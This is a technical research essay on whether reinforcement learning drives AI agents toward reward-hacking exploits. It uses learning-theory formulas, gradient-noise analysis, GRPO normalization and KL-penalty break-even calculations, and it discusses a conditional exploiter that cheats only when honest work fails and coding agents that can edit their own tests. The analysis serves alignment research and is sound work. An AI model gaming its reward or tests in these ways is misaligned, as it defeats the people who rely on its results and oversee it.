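The team re-estimated the coefficients using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the mouse does equally well in phases 2 and 3. The January estimates averaged 103 for phase 2 and 246 for phase 3, which suggests that the measure can distinguish two solutions with the same return. But the standard deviation for phase 3 was 149, and according to the revised version, these estimates vary much more than the ordinary ones, both within and between runs.

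The timing of the first phase change is mixed evidence for the formula. According to a simple equation that the team fitted to its runs, raising the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99 delays the change from about 740 training steps to 1,740. The formula predicts this delay, because wandering reduces the return less when later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, so the return gap is smaller and n* is larger. But in the fitted equation, the change also comes later when the cheese is placed at random more often. Elliott and colleagues had noted that random placement gives the mouse more to gain by leaving phase 1, which should make the change come earlier.

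### Putting numbers into the formula

The estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 203. The table combines this difference with several invented return gaps to show how the formula behaves.

| Return gap | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 20,000 trajectories |
| 0.01 | about 250,000 |
| 0.001 | about 3 million |
| 0 | never switches |

Making the gap ten times smaller raises n* about twelvefold. The simpler solution can outweigh a gap of up to 0.19 with 10,000 trajectories, but only up to 0.003 with a million.

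The switch is also abrupt. With a gap of 0.1, the two solutions are equally probable at about 20,000 trajectories. With 1% more data, the higher-return solution is tens of millions of times as probable as the simpler one. Researchers call such a jump a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water.

These sample sizes depend on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 points instead of 1, a gap of 0.1 would become 1. The learning coefficients would stay the same, because multiplying regret by a constant does not change how quickly the volume shrinks. The critical sample size would fall from 20,000 to about 1,500, even though the game and the ranking of the policies had not changed. In supervised learning, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of a probability, which fixes its scale. Rewards have no natural scale, so a value of n* means little without a convention for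 how strongly one unit of reward counts as evidence.

n* also doesn't predict when gradient descent will switch. In phase 2, the mouse never reaches the cheese when it lies below or to the right of the mouse, as it does in about 40% of episodes. Phase 3 therefore earns at least 0.3 more than phase 2, after discounting. For a gap that large, the formula puts n* below 6,000 trajectories, which is less than the 9,600 used in a single training step. Yet in one run, the mouse had not reached phase 3 after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million trajectories.

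The coefficients may not apply to small gaps either. With 250,000 trajectories, a posterior concentrated around phase 3 would have an average excess regret of 329/250,000, or about 0.001. The random walk measured the coefficient at an excess of 0.33, so using it here assumes that the volume keeps shrinking at the same rate down to an excess 250 times smaller.

### Simple exploits and complex ones

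For a coding agent, the formula makes different predictions depending on which solution is simpler and which earns more:

| | Intended solution is simpler | Exploit is simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit earns more | Intended until n*, then exploit | Exploit at every n |
| Returns are equal | Intended at every n | Exploit at every n |
| Exploit earns less | Intended at every n | Exploit until n*, then intended |

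Simplicity can therefore outweigh an exploit's higher reward only if the intended solution is simpler, and only up to n*. An exploit that is simpler and has a higher reward has lower free energy than the intended solution from the start.

Most of the alignment literature on this formula concerns the bottom right of the table. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one that fits the training data best. They derive the same threshold and conclude that training could settle on the misaligned solution when data are limited, but that with enough data we will "get what we asked for". Elliott and colleagues similarly argue that if training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have sought the corner when its designers wanted it to seek the cheese.

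If the proxy reward is flawed, more data can favor an exploit, because the exploit has the highest proxy return. More trajectories protect against simple mistakes that earn less reward, but they also remove any protection that simplicity gave against a complex exploit that earns more.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the intended solution will be the simpler one. To follow human values, a network may have to represent many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a shortcut that works on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters. If that shortcut also earns more proxy reward, a preference for simpler solutions does not protect against it.

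The conditional exploiter, which cheats only after an honest attempt fails, is probably more complex than the honest agent because it needs all the same skills as well as a way to cheat. Suppose cheating adds 20 to the learning coefficient, again an invented number. If honest work passes 80% of tasks and the exploit works on 98%, the return gap is 0.196 and n* is about 660 trajectories. If honest work passes 99%, the gap falls to 0.0098 and n* rises to about 20,000. This improvement in honest skills delays the switch about thirtyfold, but the switch still happens if the agent fails some tasks that it could pass by cheating.

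A bias toward simpler solutions can also create the loophole. Many language models learn from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn a simple pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, if this predicts people's choices about as well as a complex measure of quality. The two patterns then have nearly the same loss, so training favors the simpler one. Training a policy on this reward model amplifies the error, because longer answers earn more proxy reward.

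A low learning coefficient is also no evidence of good behavior, because it means only that many nearby parameter settings earn almost the same return. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse, who formally defined reward hacking with coauthors, goes further and argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Everything so far concerns an ideal Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues describe its relation to gradient descent as an open question. Even if we count every trajectory seen in training as part of n, they say it is unclear how the resulting posterior relates to the endpoints of training.

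The analysis relies on a weaker idea, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that when training jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior should also have a transition between the same two regions, though not necessarily at the same time. It doesn't imply that every transition in the posterior will also occur in training. The rise in estimated complexity between the mouse's phases is consistent with the hypothesis.

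The posterior can favor a rare exploit even if the agent has never tried it. An exploit that passes every test would not have produced any of the recorded failures, so its estimated regret is exactly zero whatever the data. Gradient descent reinforces the behavior it samples, so it gets no such direct evidence for the exploit until the agent happens to try it.

Murfet told Filan that it is especially hard to link the Bayesian posterior to training when two solutions are far apart in parameter space. The posterior compares their regions directly, but training has to move the parameters from one region to the other. If an exploit and an honest strategy use very different parts of the network, training may not reach the more probable one.

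Some evidence suggests that the order of events carries over to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers saw a few examples of a linear relationship in their input and had to predict the next value. They could learn a general method or memorize the relationships used in training. Gradient descent first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and then moved to the more complex memorizing one. The formula predicts the same order for a complex exploit with a better score, although the experiment used supervised learning.

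### Does the formula hold at realistic sizes?

The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as n grows without limit. At any finite n, it leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the prior can matter a great deal when n is small, and that changing it can delay or eliminate a transition.

The omitted terms could be very large. Huang and colleagues estimated a volume ratio of 10^10,000 between good and bad classifiers, which corresponds to a free energy difference of about 23,000. If the intended solution had a constant advantage of that size, the critical sample size for a gap of 0.1 would rise from 20,000 to about 255,000. Language models start reinforcement learning from a pretrained network, so a realistic prior would be concentrated around that network and could strongly favor one solution over another.

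Murfet told Filan that the estimates are accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. In other large networks, he trusts changes in the estimates more than the values themselves, which are most likely wrong. Changes in the estimates are enough to detect a transition but not to calculate n*, which depends on the size of the difference.

Dmitry Vaintrob's post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more fundamental objection. Vaintrob accepts that the formula is correct for a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. But real networks have many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He adds that the worst case need not occur in practice, so one has to check particular systems.

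Vaintrob also points out that the theory requires the flat directions in the landscape to be exactly flat in the sense it assumes. For example, a one-parameter loss of w⁴ has a λ of 1/4. Adding 0.0001w² changes λ to 1/2, because the new term dominates sufficiently close to the minimum. But it dominates only where the loss is below about 0.00000001, so it would take on the order of 100 million examples for the change to noticeably affect the posterior. With less data, 1/4 gives the better prediction, even though it is no longer the true λ. In a real network, small imperfections like this could affect a great many directions.

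Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the theory fails. One is a network that learns modular addition. An alternative theory, which experiments support, predicts that the network's free energy depends on the statistical distribution of weights across many neurons rather than on any single basin. The other is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works well if the matrix has a few important components and the rest are exactly zero, but in real networks the importance of the components declines gradually. Vaintrob finds that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong rate of growth for the free energy.

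In partial defense of the theory, Murfet says that whether the formula is useful at a given scale is an empirical question, and that experiments on toy models have confirmed the predicted transitions. Vaintrob values the field's measurements, including estimates of the learning coefficient, but argues that they often work for reasons other than the ones the theory gives.

If Vaintrob is right, λ · log n is the wrong expression for the complexity penalty in large networks, and the critical sample sizes calculated from it could be far off. A return gap would still eventually outweigh the penalty, because its contribution to the free energy grows in proportion to n, while each additional trajectory adds less to the penalty as the posterior concentrates around the minimum.

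## How the noise of gradient descent weighs depth against flatness

Gradient descent has no posterior, but the noise in its steps can also favor width over depth by knocking the parameters out of a deep, narrow basin and into a shallow, wide one. The weight on flatness depends on the learning rate and the batch size, so it need not shrink as training continues, whereas the weight on complexity in Bayesian learning shrinks as data accumulate.

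### Effective temperature

Let σ² be the variance of the gradient across training examples. Averaging over a batch of B examples cuts this to σ²/B, and the learning rate η scales each step. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues showed in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) that when steps are small, the path of training depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. An image network trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 had almost the same learning curve as one trained with 0.005 and batches of 640.

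Suppose the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. If training runs for long enough, the probability of finding the parameters at a point with loss L becomes proportional to e^(−L/T), where

T = ησ² / (2B)

This T is the effective temperature. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dai and Zhu, 2018) derives the formula in this form. Jastrzębski and colleagues print a different constant, but their own noise equation leads to this one. With a learning rate of 0.02, batches of 100 and σ² equal to 1, T is 0.0001. A Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples has the same temperature, since 1/T takes the place of the sample size n.

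### Two basins under uniform noise

Now let the exploit have a deeper, sharper basin than the intended solution, and let D be the difference in depth, which in reinforcement learning is the return gap. If both basins are bowl-shaped, the long-run odds of finding training in the exploit's basin are

P(exploit) / P(intended) = e^(D/T) · √(det H_intended / det H_exploit)

The determinant, det H, is the product of a bowl's curvatures in all directions, so the square root is a ratio of volumes. As with the two bowls earlier, 100 times the curvature means a tenth of the width, so k such directions give a volume factor of 10^(−k). The odds are even when

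D = T · k · ln 10 ≈ 2.3 · T · k

At a temperature of 0.0001, flatness can therefore outweigh a return gap of 0.023 if k is 100 and of 0.23 if k is 1,000. For the coding agent's gap of 0.18, the break-even point is about 780 directions. With 10,000 directions, the break-even gap is 2.3, which is larger than any gap a pass-or-fail reward could produce. No one has measured k for an exploit and an intended solution in a real model, so the formula shows how large a return gap flatness can offset for a given k, but it can't predict which solution training will favor.

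If two basins are equally deep, the temperature cancels out and, as Dai and Zhu point out, the flatter one is more likely at any learning rate and batch size. If their depths differ, flatness trades off against depth, and lowering the temperature gives flatness less weight. Halving the learning rate halves the difference in depth that a given difference in volume can outweigh.

Larger rewards also make flatness count for more, whereas in Bayesian learning they make depth count for more. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the depth difference by 10 but the variance of the gradient by 100, so D/T becomes ten times smaller. A larger learning rate has the same effect. GRPO largely removes the effect of reward scale by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

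### When the noise follows the curvature

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) argue in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* that near a minimum the noise covariance is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. In a small network trained on MNIST, the covariance and the Hessian had a correlation of up to 0.999.

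This changes how long training stays in a basin. To leave, the parameters have to climb to the lowest pass out of it, and the height of this climb is the barrier, Δ. Under uniform noise, the average escape time grows as e^(Δ/T), and the sharpness of the basin only multiplies the result. For noise that follows the curvature, Xie and colleagues derive

escape time = (2π / c_pass) · exp[ (2BΔ/η) · ( s/c_min + (1 − s)/c_pass ) ]

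Here c_min is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, c_pass is the size of the curvature at the pass, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Sharpness now appears in the exponent. A sharper minimum has more noise along the escape route, which acts like a higher temperature.

Suppose that a single pass separates the two solutions, 0.02 above the intended solution and 0.20 above the exploit, so the return gap is 0.18. Let the curvature be 1 at the intended solution, 100 at the exploit and 10 at the pass, with s equal to ½. With the same learning rate and batch size as before, 2B/η is 10,000, and the exponents are

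- intended solution: 10,000 × 0.02 × (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 110
- exploit: 10,000 × 0.20 × (0.5/100 + 0.5/10) = 110

The two escape times are equal. Xie and colleagues also show that the long-run probability of each basin is proportional to its escape time, so the two basins are equally likely. One direction of extra sharpness is enough here to offset the gap in depth, compared with about 780 under uniform noise.

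In this theory, flatness therefore does more than break ties between equally deep minima. Cooling does not weaken its effect, because both exponents contain the same factor of 2B/η. Halving the learning rate raises both to 220 and leaves the odds even. But sharpness can offset only a limited difference in depth. Even if the exploit were infinitely sharp, the term for the pass would remain, so in this example a return gap above 0.20 would favor the exploit whatever its curvature.

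Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a standard ten-dimensional test function and on small networks with two layers of ten units. They varied sharpness by rescaling the parameters and repeated each escape experiment 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with sharpness, batch size and learning rate as predicted. The formula assumes small noise, bowl-shaped minima and one main route between the basins.

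### Waiting for equilibrium

These odds assume that training has had time to move back and forth between the basins. In the example above, an exponent of 110 corresponds to an average wait of more than 10^49 steps before escaping a basin. The escapes that Xie and colleagues observed took between 50 and 100,000 steps.

Dai and Zhu prove that, under uniform noise, training approaches the long-run distribution, but they warn that this can take time exponential in the number of parameters. For 100 parameters, e^100 is about 10^43. They conclude that the long-run distribution reveals little about training of realistic length. The result of a finite run depends on which basin training enters and whether it can escape in the time left. A large batch or a small learning rate can leave training stuck in a sharp minimum that is unlikely under the long-run distribution.

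Experiments show that noisier training ends in flatter minima. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on pictures of clothing and found that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size came with a lower maximum curvature. Dai and Zhu saw the same on handwritten digits within 180 passes through the data. But Jastrzębski and colleagues set out to compare minima with similar losses, so their result does not show that noise leads training to a flatter minimum when a sharper one has a lower loss.

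### Noise that leads to the sharper minimum

Noise can be weaker where the loss is sharper. In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) built an example of this with two parameters and four minima. A random term pushes on the first parameter in proportion to that parameter's size. The noise therefore vanishes at the two sharper minima, where the parameter is zero, but persists at the two flatter ones, where it is not. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if the random term is strong enough and training converges at all, it converges to a sharper minimum.

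The sharper minima are also deeper. For one choice of constants, they have a loss of −1 and a total curvature of 18, compared with −0.25 and 6 for the flatter pair. The example refutes the claim that noise always leads to flat minima, but it does not show that noise can outweigh depth.

In another of their examples, noise drives training to a point with higher loss. A network with a single hidden unit has to predict a label that is −1 half the time and 2 the other half. The best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 2.25, while predicting 0 gives a loss of 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.001, training found the best prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended with both weights at zero, where the prediction is 0 and the gradient is zero for either label. This is a saddle point rather than a minimum, and its loss is 0.25 above the lowest possible.

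More recent theory treats this as the general rule. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that stochastic gradient descent approximately minimizes

loss + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient)

The added term measures how much the gradient fluctuates, which is not the same as sharpness. Xu and colleagues solve the case of a deep linear network with noisy labels. Training selects the flattest of the equally good solutions if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but a sharper one if the noise is uneven, with no upper limit on how sharp. Image classifiers, recurrent networks and transformers also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. The sharpening stopped when the team switched from small batches to the full dataset.

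As the learning rate approaches zero, the added term acts only as a tie-breaker between solutions with the same loss. At a finite learning rate, it trades off against differences in loss. With η at 0.02, it could offset a loss gap of 0.18 only if the average squared gradient were 36 higher at the exploit. It would help the intended solution only if the exploit had the noisier gradient.

### A limit on sharpness that ignores depth

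Large steps restrict sharpness even without noise. Take a bowl with curvature a and its bottom at zero. The slope at a point x is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(next) = x − ηax = (1 − ηa) · x

The distance from the bottom shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so a must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step halves the distance and switches sides. At 250, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so an error of 0.001 grows to more than 3 in 20 steps. With many parameters, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

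The bowl's depth does not appear in this calculation, because adding a constant to the loss does not change its slope. Plain gradient descent therefore imposes the constraint described earlier, with S_max equal to 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training usually runs into this limit. In full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The loss jumps up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. When the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Depth and sharpness therefore often increase together, and the step size limits the sharpness.

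These results come from small networks, but Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found the same rise in sharpness in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how large a step along the current update must be before the loss increases, which avoids computing the Hessian. In smaller language models, they also found that sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. A sharp exploit that is unstable for most of a run may therefore become stable near the end.

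Sharpness does not always rise. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that language models move from sharp regions to flatter ones early in pretraining. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize.

The limit applies to parameter settings, and the same behavior can come from both sharp and flat settings, so the rescaling objection applies here too. The limit would exclude an exploit altogether only if it were lower than the sharpness of the flattest setting that produces the exploit. Xu and colleagues calculate this minimum sharpness for deep linear networks, but no comparable figure exists for a coding agent's exploit.

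### Why Adam loosens the limit

Developers usually train large language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This shortens steps in steep directions, so the limit applies to a rescaled curvature. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that in full-batch training with Adam's usual momentum setting, this rescaled sharpness settles at 38/η. If a parameter's recent gradients have a typical size of 100, the limit on its ordinary curvature is 3,800/η.

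While the rescaled sharpness stays near its limit, the ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising. Plain gradient descent cannot enter high-curvature regions, but Adam can by adapting its step sizes, especially when the learning rate is small. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also finds that ordinary sharpness can keep rising, and it attributes part of Adam's tolerance to momentum, which raises the stability limit 19-fold at the usual setting. The stability limit therefore gives a model trained with Adam only weak protection against a sharp exploit.

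### What changes when the policy generates the data

The theories so far assume that the noise persists. In policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly using the rewards from its own attempts, the noise comes largely from the policy's random choices, so it fades as the policy becomes deterministic.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, analyze the simplest case, a repeated choice among a few actions with one parameter for each. They prove that both the noise and the curvature shrink toward zero along with the gradient. Near any policy that almost always takes the same action, the landscape is therefore flat and the noise is small, whether that action is the best or the worst. Flatness there reflects how strongly the policy favors one action, so it does not help distinguish honest work from an exploit.

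In this setting, flatness cannot outweigh even a tiny difference in average reward. Mei and colleagues prove that if no two actions have the same average reward, the probability of the action with the highest average reward approaches 1 with certainty, even though the learning rate never decreases. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to any constant learning rate, however large. If two actions have the same average reward, the one that is already more probable tends to become more so, which means the starting policy breaks the tie and flatness plays no part.

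However, training can take a long time to favor the action with the higher reward. In simulations with ten actions, reward had a long plateau when the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%. If a policy chooses between honest work and an exploit that earns 0.18 more, following the average update with a learning rate of 0.01 takes about 30,000 steps to raise the exploit's probability from 1% to 50%, and about 2.8 million steps if it starts at 0.01%. Reducing the return gap to 0.018 makes both take ten times as long.

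A neural network shares its parameters across tasks, so valleys between solutions are possible again and these guarantees no longer hold. But noise still depends on the pass rate. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the gradient on a task is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the probability of passing. The reward's variance is also J(1 − J), which is 0.16 at a pass rate of 80% and about 0.02 at 98%. When GRPO samples eight attempts per group, all eight pass in about 17% of groups at the lower pass rate and 85% at the higher one, and those groups produce no update.

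Training is therefore less noisy around an exploit that works almost every time than around honest work that succeeds on eight attempts out of ten. If training drifts toward solutions with small fluctuations, as Xu and colleagues argue, the noise could push training toward the exploit even when its basin is sharper. This is a conjecture, because their theory covers supervised learning. It would not apply to an agent that always repairs some faults and never repairs others, since its reward on each task would not vary.

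GRPO has an opposing effect at high pass rates. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, its steps shrink more slowly than the step size that Suk and Duan can prove safe. By their formulas, the ratio of GRPO's step size to the safe one grows as √(J/(1 − J)), where J is the pass rate. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 80% and 7 at 98%. They suggest that this overshooting may explain why training sometimes stalls below 100%. They also construct a case in which steps that are too large drive the pass rate down to zero, even though every update points in a helpful direction. Overshooting could make it harder to perfect an exploit that already works almost every time, but it would hinder equally reliable honest work just as much.

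It is less clear whether policy-gradient training reaches the edge of stability. Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in Q-learning, a method that learns to predict the return of each action. On simplified Atari games, DQN's sharpness reached the stability limit when the algorithm learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but leveled off below the limit when it learned from its own play. C51's sharpness showed no consistent pattern and went far above the limit when that algorithm learned from its own play. The limit that holds reliably in full-batch supervised learning may therefore not be what restrains an agent that generates its own data.

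For language models, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changes the weights mainly in low-curvature directions of the pretrained network, while supervised fine-tuning changes them in the dominant directions. If exploits also lie along low-curvature directions, a limit on sharpness would rarely exclude them. Kim and colleagues, however, say that ordinary training of this kind tends toward sharper minima when it optimizes only reward, so they add a penalty on sharpness.

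## Whether reinforcement learning finds the higher-paying exploit

Depth, sharpness and noise can decide between two solutions only if training reaches both. An agent that learns from its own attempts has to try an exploit before the exploit's reward can affect it. In the basic policy-gradient method, each attempt changes the parameters by

change in θ = η · A · (gradient of log π(attempt))

The gradient here is the direction that makes the attempt more probable, and A, the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. An exploit that appears in none of the attempts adds nothing to the update, whether it would earn 1% more than honest work or a hundred times as much. Its probability can still change, because a network that learns one behavior often becomes more likely to produce similar ones, but this change does not depend on the exploit's reward.

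### Waiting for the first exploit

Suppose the starting policy uses the exploit in one attempt out of a million (p₀ = 10⁻⁶), and each training step samples 8,192 attempts, for example 16 at each of 512 tasks. If the probability stays at p₀ until the exploit appears, the first one takes 1/(8,192 × 10⁻⁶), or about 122 steps on average. The exploit would appear within 85 steps in half of all runs, but in about 9% it would still not have appeared after 300.

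With 256 attempts per step, the average wait is about 3,900 steps. If p₀ is 10⁻⁹, the wait is about 122,000 steps even with the larger batch. This calculation doesn't depend on the return gap or on how flat either solution is. A model that fails to learn a profitable exploit may just have sampled it too rarely. This could explain the failure of six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without examples of hacking.

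### From a rare exploit to a dominant one

One sample rarely changes a policy much, so the next question is how quickly the exploit spreads. Take a policy that chooses between honest work and an exploit, with one parameter for each, and let p be the probability of the exploit. In a softmax policy, the usual kind, the difference between the two parameters equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The return is the honest return plus p × gap. Gradient ascent raises the exploit's parameter at a rate of p(1 − p) × gap and lowers the other at the same rate, so the log-odds grow at

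2p(1 − p) × gap

per unit of training time, where a unit is 1/η steps. While p is small, a change in the log-odds changes p in proportion to p itself, so p grows at about 2p² × gap. Solving this equation gives the time until the exploit takes over half of the attempts:

takeover time ≈ 1 / (2 × gap × p₀)

The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for softmax policies, each update multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of that action's advantage. The log-odds of the exploit then grow at a constant rate equal to the gap, so an exploit with starting probability p₀ takes over in a time of about log(1/p₀)/gap. The table adds the natural gradient and a rarer exploit to the earlier example, which had a gap of 0.18, a learning rate of 0.01 and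 no sampling noise.

| Starting probability | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 steps | 2,600 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 million | 5,100 |
| 1 in a million | 280 million | 7,700 |

If the exploit is a hundred times rarer, the ordinary gradient takes about a hundred times as long, but the natural gradient takes only about 2,600 more steps. So rarity can delay an exploit under the ordinary gradient as much as a tiny return gap can. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) confirms that the natural gradient converges much faster in the long run but finds that one common version has more severe plateaus in some examples.

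When there are several exploits, reinforcement learning may not find the highest-reward one first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts with a probability of 5% and another action with 1%, training comes close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, training first moves toward the other action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

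### How normalization hides the size of the gap

The formulas above use raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose that one of 16 attempts is an exploit that earns x more than the other 15, which all earn the same. The exploit is then 15x/16 above the average, and the standard deviation is x√15/16, so

A = (15x/16) / (x√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.9

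The x cancels, so the exploit gets the same advantage whether it earns 0.01 or 1 more than the rest. While the exploit is rare, this advantage of about 3.9 replaces the gap in the growth formula, so an exploit that earns 0.01 more spreads roughly 400 times as fast as it would with raw rewards. (Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 3.75 instead of 3.9.)

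*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. For a gap of x, the exploit's advantage is then 15x/16, which is 0.0094 for a gap of 0.01 and 0.94 for a gap of 1. Dr. GRPO was meant to fix a different problem, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions on which almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies this effect for pass-or-fail rewards. With large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the pass rate p, while GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is about 10 at a pass rate of 1% and 2 at 50%, so GRPO gives a small improvement five times as much weight at the lower rate. The division matters even for an exploit that earns a full point more. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving it out cuts the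 advantage of a single success about threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

The cancellation happens only when the other attempts all earn the same reward. If eight honest attempts pass, seven fail and an exploit earns 1.01, the exploit's advantage is 0.90, against 0.88 for an honest pass. The gap is therefore hidden mainly on tasks where honest attempts all fail or all succeed. When they all succeed, discounting can still let a quicker exploit earn more. If every honest repair takes 15 steps and earns 0.86, an exploit that earns 0.95 by finishing sooner gets the full advantage of 3.9.

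Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the size of an exploit's reward under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks scored by a language model and added a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words. On health questions, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. If onset time were inversely proportional to the bonus, hacking would have begun at about step 40 with the largest bonus. With a bonus for a particular format on another dataset, onset moved only from step 316 to step 262.

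Growth after onset depended even less on the bonus. The share of high-scoring answers in the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every setting. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard to produce. Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time when asked for it directly. GRPO's division may also have contributed, but it could not have hidden the bonus completely because the ordinary scores varied too.

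### The break-even gap under a KL penalty

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y of the new policy π. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must not change the objective, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every output. Rearranging gives

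π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

The probability of each output is its starting probability times an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a rare exploit, the odds against honest work are about p₀ · e^(gap/β), which are even when

gap = β × log(1/p₀)

For β = 0.05 and p₀ = 10⁻⁶, the break-even gap is 0.05 × 13.8, or 0.69. An exploit that earns 0.18 more than honest work has a probability of about 1 in 27,000 at the optimum. If β falls to 0.01, the break-even gap falls to 0.14, and the same exploit becomes 66 times as likely as honest work.

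The formula applies to each task separately, so the penalty protects less than the average gap of about 0.2 suggests. On a task that the coding agent always repairs, the exploit gets no extra reward and its probability stays at one in a million. On a task the agent never repairs, the exploit gets a reward of 1 and honest work gets 0. That gap exceeds 0.69, so at the optimum the agent cheats almost every time. The optimal policy is therefore the conditional exploiter described earlier.

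If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the starting policy, whatever β is, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The starting policy therefore decides between outputs with equal rewards, and when rewards differ, its preference is weighed against the difference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that as β shrinks, any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy. Some developers set β to zero, which reduces the break-even gap to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* does this, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy changes. That argument is less convincing for a coding agent that can edit its own tests.

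The penalty does not favor flat minima, even though its optimum looks like the Bayesian posterior, with β in place of 1/n. The Bayesian formula weighs regions of parameter space, whereas p₀ is a probability over outputs. An exploit with a p₀ of 10⁻⁶ therefore has the same break-even gap whether the parameters that produce it lie in a wide basin or a narrow one. Rescaling a network's layers changes its sharpness but not its outputs, so it leaves the penalty unchanged. For small parameter changes, the KL divergence does depend on a curvature matrix, the Fisher information, but this matrix measures how quickly outputs change near the starting policy. An exploit's sharpness is how quickly its return falls when the parameters move.

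### When rare outputs earn enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not exponentially rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

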